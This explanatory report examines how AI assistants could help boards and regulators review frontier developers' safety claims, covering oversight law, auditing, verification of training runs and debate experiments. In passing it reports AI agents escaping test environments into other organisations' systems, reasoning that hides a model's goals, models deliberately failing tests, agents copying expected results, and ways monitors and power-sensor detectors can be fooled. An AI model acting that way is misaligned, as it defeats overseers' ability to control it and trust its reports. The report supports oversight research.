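# Using AI to help nontechnical boards and regulators review AI developers' decisions

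## Who oversees AI developers, and what they cannot judge for themselves

A few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, or frontier models. Directors, trustees and public officials have some authority over these developers, but many of these overseers have no technical training in AI, and they rely on reports that the developers' own staff write. AI systems can now read long technical documents and answer questions about them in plain language, so one idea is to give overseers an AI assistant that would go through a developer's evidence, suggest questions and check the developer's claims. How much that could help depends on what the overseers lack, which a decision from the summer of 2026 illustrates fairly well.

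### A decision about a training run

OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that the company said on 18 August it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It also held back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

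If a director with no technical background had to say whether the training should go on, they would have the definition of the threshold, the staff's finding that the model meets it, and a description of the safeguards. OpenAI describes a monitoring system that examines what a model does with its tools and what it writes while reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system finds something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

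A director can follow all of that and notice that every team on the list works for OpenAI. A careful reader might also notice that the first time limit starts only once the monitor has flagged something, so the promise does not cover whatever the monitor misses. But a director cannot estimate how much it misses or tell how far to trust the written reasoning it reads. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research, some of it from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, in which this reasoning did not always accurately reflect a model's goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to keep that risk low. That may be true, but the director has no evidence for it beyond his statement.

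Disagreement among developers makes oversight harder. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had said that its own most capable models would need no pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The models differ, so both companies could be correct. A director at either company would have had a professional document with a firm conclusion and little means of judging whether it was sound.

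### What overseers can demand

The overseers closest to an AI developer's decisions are within the company's own structure. A board can ask management for documents and replace the chief executive. Some developers have an additional body, such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose members of Anthropic's board, or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which sits under the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the committee can halt a release, but the wiki's own check found no explicit statement of that power in its source. Some overseers have technical training, such as the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, but lawyers and retired officials on such bodies usually do not.

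Among public authorities, the European Commission has the strongest powers. They come from the EU's AI Act, cover providers of general-purpose models, and have been enforceable only since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's text of *Article 91*, it can request a provider's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and *Article 93* lets it request safeguards or ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman publicly mentioned recall as an option for extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for Brussels to do so in connection with specific incidents. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at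 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

On paper, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for access to everything a provider's own employees can reach, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the machines that host it. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing.

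In practice, the European Commission's AI Office has so far sent letters requesting information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. More followed in the autumn, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. On 6 November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen explained that the companies had filed incident reports, but Brussels still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves do not always know what their agents are doing.

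The scope of the rules is also disputed, which matters for training runs. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing unless a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists think the Act does not cover the recent test incidents, and that as of October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction. On either reading, the Commission may have little power over a decision like the one about Astra's training until the model is on sale or does some damage.

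American states have weaker powers, but some of them get information from inside the company earlier. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template shared by three laws: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which both take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their *internal* use of frontier models, as Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) explains. California already requires such summaries, which go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so officials in both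 states should learn something about models that nobody outside the company can use yet. In Illinois, developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Illinois is also the first state to require an outside audit. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party to check their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million the first time a developer breaks the law and $3 million after that. The maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the audit rule covers.

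Federal arrangements are voluntary. The White House knew in August of OpenAI's plan to delay Astra because the company chose to tell it, an official acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that tests the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the auditors' reports. The accord has no penalties and does not name the auditors or specify what they must test. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that the administration and the signatories added on 3 December.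 The companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027.

If they keep to that, directors at several of the largest developers will soon be reading audit reports on model safety, whether or not they have training in the subject.

### The expertise gap

Most of these rules entitle an overseer to see a developer's documents, and in the EU the model too. More documents do not close the expertise gap, which is the difference between what a developer's staff can judge and what the overseer can. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as an auditor with none, because auditors first need access to people. He also thinks an audit team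 must include every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit the work of the missing roles.

Most researchers able to evaluate frontier AI systems work for the developers, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway's opinion piece *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in fields such as aviation, finance and medical software. They estimated, as a rough first approximation, that a public body in the EU or US might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI.

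Even experts with good access can get test results that vary with who seems to be running the test. Krywko describes work by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, that kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. The model's answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. The effects were small on average, but such results are hard for anyone to interpret, and a director sees them at second or third hand.

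### Borrowing expertise from auditors

The most developed answer to this gap is to hire outside experts. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using deep, secure access to non-public information. They argue that publication alone would not be enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They would give the full, unredacted audit report to boards and, in some cases, to regulators.

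Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice and relies heavily on information the company supplies. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more and take less on trust. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. So a clean audit in 2027 will mean roughly that the auditors found nothing wrong in what they saw. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.

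Who should choose an AI developer's auditor is disputed. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed "independent verification organizations", and Connecticut has already enacted a pilot with up to five of them. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, support the bill, arguing that the public knows about the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies disclosed them. Both have long supported the idea, and Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that turned it into model legislation. Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, because an insurer loses its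 own money if it misjudges the risk. Stein and colleagues would have public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests and leave governance and security audits mostly to private firms under public oversight.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, with access like that of the internal risk teams. That might meet Chiodo's demand for people, but he and the law professor Lilian Edwards both told Krywko that evaluators who share an office with staff risk losing their impartiality.

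Most of these schemes end with somebody handing a report to a person who cannot redo the work.

### Unequal dialogue

Civilian governments have long faced a version of this problem with professional armies. In *Supreme Command* (2002), the strategy scholar Eliot Cohen argued that four wartime leaders, Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, questioned their commanders constantly, often about details, and expected blunt answers. This went against a common doctrine that civilians should set the aims of a war and leave its conduct to the generals. Cohen called the practice an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak freely but the civilian leader makes the final decision. The leader does not need to be the better soldier, because close questioning brings out the assumptions in a plan and shows where the experts disagree.

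Cohen chose four leaders who won, so his examples cannot show whether the questioning helped or whether such gifted leaders would have succeeded without it. The same questioning from a leader with worse judgment would be meddling. A more modest version of the idea still holds, in which directors ask hard questions but leave the technical findings alone. This takes some staff time, but it avoids the danger of overruling a finding on a hunch.

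The comparison between generals and AI developers holds where a decision is only partly technical. Whether to continue a training run depends on how capable the model is and how good the monitor is, but also on how much risk to accept on other people's behalf, and engineers have no special claim to decide that. The comparison fits boards better than regulators, because a board can dismiss a chief executive much as Lincoln dismissed McClellan, while an EU official can fine a company or restrict its product but cannot give its staff orders. It fails in two respects. A general serves the same state as the civilian who questions him, while a developer's staff work for a company that stands to gain or lose money from the decision. Lincoln could also learn within weeks whether a general's assurances were reliable, because armies won or lost battles, but boards and regulators get no such evidence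 about a safeguard that no model has yet seriously tried to defeat.

### What an assistant would do

Churchill questioned his departments with help from a small statistical section, led by the physicist Frederick Lindemann, that reworked the figures ministries sent. An AI assistant would give a director or an official similar help, though directors keep their own legal duties whichever tool they use. The proposed work divides into three jobs.

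*Reading documents* means finding what a long report states and explaining it in plain words, for example by locating the developer's list of safeguards in 186 pages and defining each term. *Suggesting questions* means pointing out what the overseer should ask the staff. For example, the wording of OpenAI's 30-minute target should lead an overseer to ask how often the monitor misses what it should catch, but a reader without training could easily overlook that question. *Checking claims* means comparing a statement with another source, such as a different page of the same report, an earlier version, or the underlying record.

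How much an AI assistant can check depends on its form. A chat system can use only the documents the overseer supplies. It can find that two pages contradict each other, but if both repeat the same false figure, it has no other source to check them against. An agent can search records itself, including training logs, incident tickets, code and perhaps staff messages. Given the alert log, an agent could test whether the teams cleared every alert or paused within the half hour, provided the log is complete and the developer gives the agent access. The Commission's employee-level access would allow this in principle. A director would have to get access from management. Brundage and colleagues suggest a variant for auditors, in which an AI system summarises or analyses material too sensitive to share directly, so the human reviewer sees only the system's account of it.

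Lindemann worked for Churchill, but an AI assistant comes from a supplier, the organisation that trains or hosts it, and the strongest assistants come from the same few companies that need overseeing. This creates the circularity problem, in which the tool for checking a developer depends on that developer or on firms with similar interests. If the supplier is the developer being overseen, training may have unintentionally made the assistant lenient with its maker's documents, and the developer may be able to see what the overseer asks. Using a competitor's assistant keeps the questions private from the developer, but the competitor has its own stake in how strictly the industry is regulated, and two models with similar training may make the same mistakes. The obvious remedies are to choose the supplier carefully and test the assistant first. When the Commission judges a human expert's independence,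 its rules require it to consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contract over at least the previous 12 months with the provider under review *or any other provider*. Under those rules, an assistant from any frontier developer would have at least one of these factors counting against it.

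## What an AI assistant can check in a developer's documents

Suppose for now that an overseer has found an assistant with no stake in the developer, and gives it the developer's latest report.

### Splitting a report into claims

A system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities, tests and risks, can mix measurements, plans and opinions in a single paragraph, so a review has to start by separating them. The safety case, a format already used in nuclear power and aviation, helps with this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. A safety case contains objectives (for example, keeping the yearly chance of a disaster below a stated level), arguments that the developer has met them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, meaning the conditions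 under which the conclusion holds. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

Even if a report does not follow this format, an assistant can sort its sentences into the four parts. For example, OpenAI's statement that it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes is an objective, while a log of how long past alerts took would be evidence. A hurried reader can easily mistake one for the other. If an objective has no evidence supporting it, the overseer can ask about that.

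Critics argue that safety cases create a false sense of assurance, because good ones are very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. An assistant that turns a 186-page report into a tidy list may likewise lead a director to think somebody has checked the claims, when the assistant has only sorted them.

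The assistant then checks each claim on the list. It notes whether the supporting evidence is in the report, in another document, or missing. It compares the claim with the rest of the report, the developer's earlier reports, and public facts. It then drafts questions for the staff about anything that is inconsistent or unsupported. Their answers are also claims, so the last step is to compare them with raw records.

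### A run that stayed under 10^26 operations

A developer might tell its board that a training run, the computation that produces or changes a model, stayed under 10^26 operations. An operation is a single arithmetic calculation. The figure matters because some laws apply only above it. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and Latham & Watkins give the same threshold for the Illinois act. Both laws count the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York's amended RAISE Act is similar, though an overseer there should check its exact wording. Only a few models exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and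 Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

Say the developer's report mentions 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, running for 60 days. The assistant can multiply these:

50,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 5,184,000 seconds ≈ 2.59 × 10^26 operations

At top speed, the chips would have performed about 2.59 × 10^26 operations, well over the threshold of 10^26. The developer's claim that the run stayed under the threshold can still be true, because chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. The share of their top speed that they achieve is called utilisation. At 40% utilisation the run used about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold, but at 35% it used about 0.91 × 10^26, which is under. The claim holds only if utilisation was below about 38.6%, and a report might mention utilisation once or leave it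 out.

The assistant can then look for other evidence about this number. If the developer reported 45% on similar chips a year earlier, 35% would be surprising. The chip maker's published specifications would show whether 10^15 is the right top speed, since a chip's rated speed depends on the number format it uses.

The main question for the staff is therefore how the developer measured utilisation. A good answer would name the measuring instrument, the period it covered and the top speed the developer divided by. An answer such as "we assumed 35%, which is typical" would leave the claim unsupported. The overseer can also ask for a count of operations that does not use utilisation. For a standard language model, engineers commonly estimate this by multiplying the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text,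 then multiplying the result by about six. If both methods give about the same total, the claim is much stronger.

The assistant should also notice that the developer's claim covers only the run, while the laws count all the computation that went into the model. The bill text from the Illinois General Assembly includes modifications that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". If this run built on an older model, the older model's computation probably counts too. At 35% utilisation, the run leaves room for only about 0.09 × 10^26 further operations, which the same chips would use up in about six days. A week of reinforcement learning on those chips could therefore put the model over the legal threshold, even if the developer's claim about the run is correct.

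For the last step, an agent with access to the developer's systems could add up the hours from the scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to chips) and read each chip's recorded utilisation. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's bill would give a separate count of the hours, but not the utilisation.

### Consistent and true

Suppose a developer's report gives 35% utilisation on one page and 0.91 × 10^26 operations on another. The assistant can confirm that these figures agree, but they would still agree if the real utilisation had been 45% and the real total near 1.17 × 10^26.

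If two statements contradict each other, even an overseer with no technical knowledge can be confident that at least one is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that statements are true, unless the sources had no chance to coordinate, as with a developer's figure and a cloud company's invoice. When an assistant reports that a claim "checks out", the overseer should ask what it checked the claim against.

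### Six kinds of claim

Some claims about training are fairly easy to record. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists details such as the dataset versions, training code, settings, chip type, and start and end times of a run. Claims about how well a company tested its model or how it designed the training are harder to record. The table uses invented wording for six claims that a director might see in a system card or board paper.

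| Claim | What would verify it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute used:** "The run stayed under 10^26 operations." | Scheduler logs and utilisation records for the whole run, compared with invoices or power readings | Developer; cloud company or data-centre operator |
| **Data excluded:** "We removed material on making pathogens." | A search of the data that the run actually used, plus records linking that data to the finished model | Developer's data team |
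| **Test results:** "The model failed nine of ten hacking tasks." | Full transcripts and scoring code; a repeat of the test by outsiders on the same version of the model | Developer; outside evaluators, if it hired any |
| **How hard the tests pushed the model:** "We made a strong effort to bring out its abilities." | Instructions, tools, number of attempts and time limits; a second team that tries to raise the score | Developer's test team; outside evaluators |
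| **What reward signals saw:** "No grader read the model's written reasoning." | The code and settings of every grader at every stage of training, with samples of what each one received | Developer's training team |
| **Incidents during training:** "There were two alerts, both false." | Alert logs, incident tickets, staff messages and interviews | Developer's security team; individual staff; any outside organisation the model reached |

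In reinforcement learning, the reward signal comes from a grader (a program or another model) that scores what the model does. If the grader also reads the model's written reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would make a monitor that reads that reasoning, such as OpenAI's, less reliable. Only the developer can show what its graders received.

Test effort is easy to overlook because a weak test can produce an accurate but misleading number. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, to find errors planted in astrophysics papers. It found 29% of them with a one-sentence instruction and 61% with detailed instructions, using the same model and tools. Reporting only the lower figure would understate the agent's ability by about half. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to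 choose their own measures instead of validating the company's, which would help with this problem.

The developer holds most of the decisive evidence in all six rows. An assistant that has only the system card can raise a good question about every claim, but it can settle a claim only by finding a contradiction.

### How well AI systems find errors

Finding contradictions is still useful if the assistant does it reliably. The best measurements of that reliability come from checking scientific papers. Like system cards, these papers report tests, quote figures in several places and draw conclusions that the figures may not support.

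In the spring of 2025, AI systems were poor at finding errors in scientific papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers containing 91 errors. The papers' own authors had acknowledged the errors, which were serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. Son and colleagues asked ten models to list the errors in each paper. The best, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them. Only 6.1% of the problems it reported, about one in 16, matched a known error. Son and colleagues also ran each model eight times, and it rarely found the same errors again.

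Results a year later were much better, though they are hard to compare. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that divides a paper into segments, assigns more computation to the difficult ones, and then merges the results. The researchers tested it on the 29 SPOT errors that involved equations or proofs in mathematics and computer science. The system found 26, while a single request to its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16. The researchers used a more lenient grader than SPOT's and say the numbers are therefore not directly comparable. Google was also testing its own product, and the errors were already public, so the newer model could have been trained on some of them.

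Jayaram and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate for this test, but they explain why simply running the model repeatedly is a poor solution. If a model lists ten possible problems each time and has a 10% chance of including a critical error, a reader who runs it ten times must check about 100 reported problems to find one that is critical. Google also offered the tool to authors submitting to two computer science conferences. More than 90% of those who answered the survey called the feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other found it mostly or entirely factual. The authors could tell which comments were wrong because they had written the papers, but a director would find that much harder.

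The study by Zubeldia and colleagues comes closest to what an overseer needs because it measured both missed errors and false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave them to twelve reviewing systems. The best systems found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Their own system, Skepthical, which uses models from three companies, scored highest in astrophysics. A single model, GPT-5.5, with long instructions, scored highest in machine learning. In most cases, less than 10% of the problems that general-purpose systems reported in unaltered papers were clearly false.

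In both fields, Skepthical found more than 80% of the "general issues," a category that includes contradictions between a paper's abstract and its body. When the leading systems reported such an issue in an unaltered paper, they were clearly wrong only 3% of the time. When they reported a mathematical error, they were wrong 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A director reviewing a system card could therefore raise a reported contradiction with the staff more or less directly, but should have someone check a reported mathematical error first.

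The assistants did worst at catching citation errors, where a paper misreports its source. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 47% of these errors and no other system found more than 27%. Skepthical's design forces it to open the cited papers, whereas Claude Code could have downloaded them but never did. An overseer whose assistant says it compared a report with last year's version should ask for the passages it used from both.

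Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of the errors in Google's test. In the astrophysics papers, it found 12% with a one-sentence instruction and 37% with detailed instructions. The errors, instructions and graders differed between the tests, so neither test shows how good the model is in general. Overseers will get much more from an assistant by telling it exactly what to compare than by asking it to "review this report".

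Weaker models can fail badly. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gave two older open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) papers with 145 planted contradictions. The models found 12.1% of them, or 22.2% when he told them to cross-check figures and tables. When he gave them the text without the figures, half of their reviews described the figures anyway. They also gave papers average scores between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10, whether human reviewers had rated them 3.4 or 6.8. A board that keeps its papers on its own machines for secrecy might choose an open-weight model, and would need to check that it does better than these. The board should also be wary of asking for an overall grade.

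None of these researchers tested a system card. Zubeldia and colleagues limited their papers to 20 pages, while Anthropic's safety report had 186, and an assistant can miss more in a longer document. They also planted only objective errors that a reader can locate, and left out questions such as whether the experiments were adequate, which are often the important ones for an overseer. An overseer can therefore reasonably hope that an assistant will detect 70 or 80% of the contradictions within a report, but it will probably do worse at judging the report's overall soundness. Finding out whether directors make better judgments with such help would take experiments with people.

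### How well AI systems reproduce results

An assistant with code and computing power could also rerun a developer's test. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents can reproduce the main result of a machine learning paper. It used 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in the field, and fixed the target number for each in advance. When a paper's code, data and trained model were available, the best agent reproduced 41% of the results. When the agent had to train the model itself, it reproduced 27%. Without the code, the best rate was 15%.

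Three of the four agents ran on open-weight models, so these figures may understate what the strongest systems can do. The agents also gave up early, using an average of 29% of their computing budget on failed attempts. Salunkhe and colleagues note that recent models have come close to the top score on an older benchmark, where agents only had to rerun code that was known to work.

A failed reproduction gives an overseer little information, because the agent may have made a mistake or the paper may have left out a detail. Even careful human researchers often fail. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the original code. A successful reproduction is much better evidence, provided the agent ran the experiment and did not copy the expected answer.

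To catch agents that copied numbers from the paper whose results they were meant to reproduce, Salunkhe and colleagues had another AI system, Claude Sonnet 5, grade the agents. They told it to treat each agent's final report as unverified claims. It traced every reported number back to the computation that produced it and, if the records left doubt, wrote its own code to recalculate the result. An agent that had copied a number got zero. Three people graded the same runs without seeing the AI's scores, and the AI's verdicts on which results the agents had reproduced agreed with theirs at 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement.

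This resembles the last step of an overseer's review, in which the assistant compares a statement with the raw records. The grader's task was easier, though, because its records came from a test the researchers had set up, while an overseer's assistant would see only the records a company chose to hand over.

### Checking the training run itself

Nobody can check a frontier training run by repeating it. Salunkhe and colleagues limited each paper to 96 hours on one high-end chip, and the run in the example above would have used 72 million chip-hours, 750,000 times as much. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to verify a training run with much less computation. If they succeed, an assistant could compare the developer's report with evidence that the developer could not easily alter.

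The simplest method is a signed record. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes that the developer sign its claims about training and attach them to a digital fingerprint of the finished model. Anyone who receives the model can then confirm that the claims were made about that model and that nobody has changed them since. The signature does not show that the claims were true.

Stronger methods involve redoing a small part of the work. In Proof-of-Learning, the developer saves snapshots of the model during training, and a verifier repeats a few of the steps between them. *OVIG* (2026) compares this with two alternatives. Cryptographic proofs can give very strong guarantees but still take too much computation for routine use on large models. Trusted hardware (chips that produce evidence of what they have run) is efficient, but an attacker may be able to get around its protections.

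*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that makes a signed record of every training step as it happens. Each record includes fingerprints of the model before and after the step and of the data that went in. It is also linked to the record before it, so nobody can remove or replace one without breaking the chain. The system also repeats randomly chosen steps to check that the results match. If it repeats 1% of the steps and a developer has falsified 300, the chance that it misses all of them is 0.99^300, or about 5%. With only 10 false steps the chance is about 90%, so random repetition is much better at catching sustained cheating than a brief lapse. These estimates are simplified, since the fingerprints should catch some cheating by themselves.

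With such a record, a verifier could check whether a particular text was used in training, which is the kind of evidence required for the "data excluded" row in the table. The system slowed training by at most 19% in tests on small models, of up to about 2 billion parameters. Nobody yet knows how it would perform on a frontier run. Checking works best when the verifier can see the training data as well as the model, but developers would be reluctant to allow that. The check matches exact text, so it would probably miss a paraphrase of a banned document.

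Other researchers measure the hardware from outside, without relying on the developer's software. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single AI chip, recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, such as answering requests, and trained a detector to flag anything that looked different. The detector caught at least 99.9% of the five-second periods in which he ran hidden training, including training disguised in five ways, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

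However, the detector depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recording that set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one kind of disguised training. It raised no extra alarms, so an inspector would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Running some undisguised training as a test did not reveal the problem, because the detector still caught that. The method is promising for detecting a secret run on chips that the developer says are doing something else, but it would not show what the developer was training, and the test covered one chip rather than 50,000.

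Compute accounting is the most relevant idea for the compute claim. A data-centre operator keeps a register of its jobs and shows that they account for all the available chip-hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines this with rerunning part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust. The combination could eventually give an overseer an independent check on utilisation. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list working out utilisation from physical measurements such as power use as an unsolved research problem. They expect that developers could probably get around verification that relies on chips and sensors until the research has advanced a good deal. In late 2026, a director checking utilisation therefore still has to rely mainly on the developer's logs.

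### What documents cannot reveal

Baker and colleagues separate the task of checking a developer's account of the computing it declared from the task of checking that it declared all of its computing. An AI assistant can help with the first. But even a very good assistant cannot learn from the documents that a developer trained a model on chips they never mention, or that staff skipped a dangerous-capability test or had an incident that nobody recorded. Sometimes the developer does not know either. For example, a model that deliberately did badly on a test might leave a record that looks like ordinary failure.

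If last year's system card described a test that this year's leaves out, an AI assistant should say so. Often the quickest way to learn why the test was omitted is to ask the people who were there. Baker and colleagues count staff interviews and whistleblower programmes among the methods that are closest to ready, because they need no new technology. But these methods depend on how many people know about a violation and whether they are willing to talk. The assistant can help an overseer prepare for an interview by listing what the documents leave out, which also makes the overseer harder to dismiss.

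## Experiments on whether AI help improves nonexperts' judgment

Finding a contradiction in a system card is useful only if the overseer then judges better. Measuring that requires comparing people's judgments with and without AI on questions with known answers. The closest experiments mostly used paid online participants, not directors or AI regulators, and their questions concerned science, health, politics or films, not training runs. Like overseers, though, the participants had to judge claims in an unfamiliar field with help from a system that knew more.

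### Debate and consultancy

In *consultancy*, one AI system argues for an answer to a question before a judge who knows less. The experimenters choose which answer the system must defend, and they assign it the wrong one about half the time. In *debate*, two AI systems defend opposite answers before the judge, usually over a fixed number of rounds.

Debate might work because confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. Suppose one AI assistant defends a developer's claim that its training run stayed under 10^26 operations, and another attacks the claim. Even if the defender fills a page with correct details about chips and running time, the attacker only has to point out that the total depends on a utilisation of 35%, and that the report does not explain how that figure was measured. A director who would not have noticed this can check the report and see that the explanation is missing.

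Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They assumed that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. The assumption could fail if a dishonest debater builds an argument so tangled that the honest debater cannot point to a single flaw the judge can check. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It seems a real danger with system cards, where a weakness may be spread over dozens of tests.

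In early experiments, whether debate helped depended on who could see the evidence. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when only the debaters could read the source text, with nonexpert human judges reaching up to 88% accuracy on hard reading questions. The same year, Kenton and colleagues used weaker models as judges and included tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal infer in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that some of the earlier gains came from giving the judge evidence, not from better checking.

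A director who has two assistants read a 186-page report instead of reading it is in much the same position as the judges in Khan's experiment, while a director who has the relevant page open is closer to the position of Kenton's judges.

### Ten discoveries and 507 people

Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total to test whether debate can correct people who start out wrong, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that the public knows little about, such as mirror molecules and lab-grown embryo models. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair.

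Each judge first answered a general question, such as whether humans have built aircraft that fly faster than sound. The answers split the judges into two roughly equal groups, based on whether their general belief was right. The judges then chose between two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, either read an AI debate or questioned an AI consultant, and chose again. In one pair of statements, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for research on them but gave up because they were not viable.

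Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, with three turns each of at most 100 words. The copy defending the true statement cited Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The other argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," which is persuasive to a reader who does not know that Concorde flew.

Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. Even so, the consultant raised people's average confidence more (from 57 to 73) than debate did (from 58 to 68).

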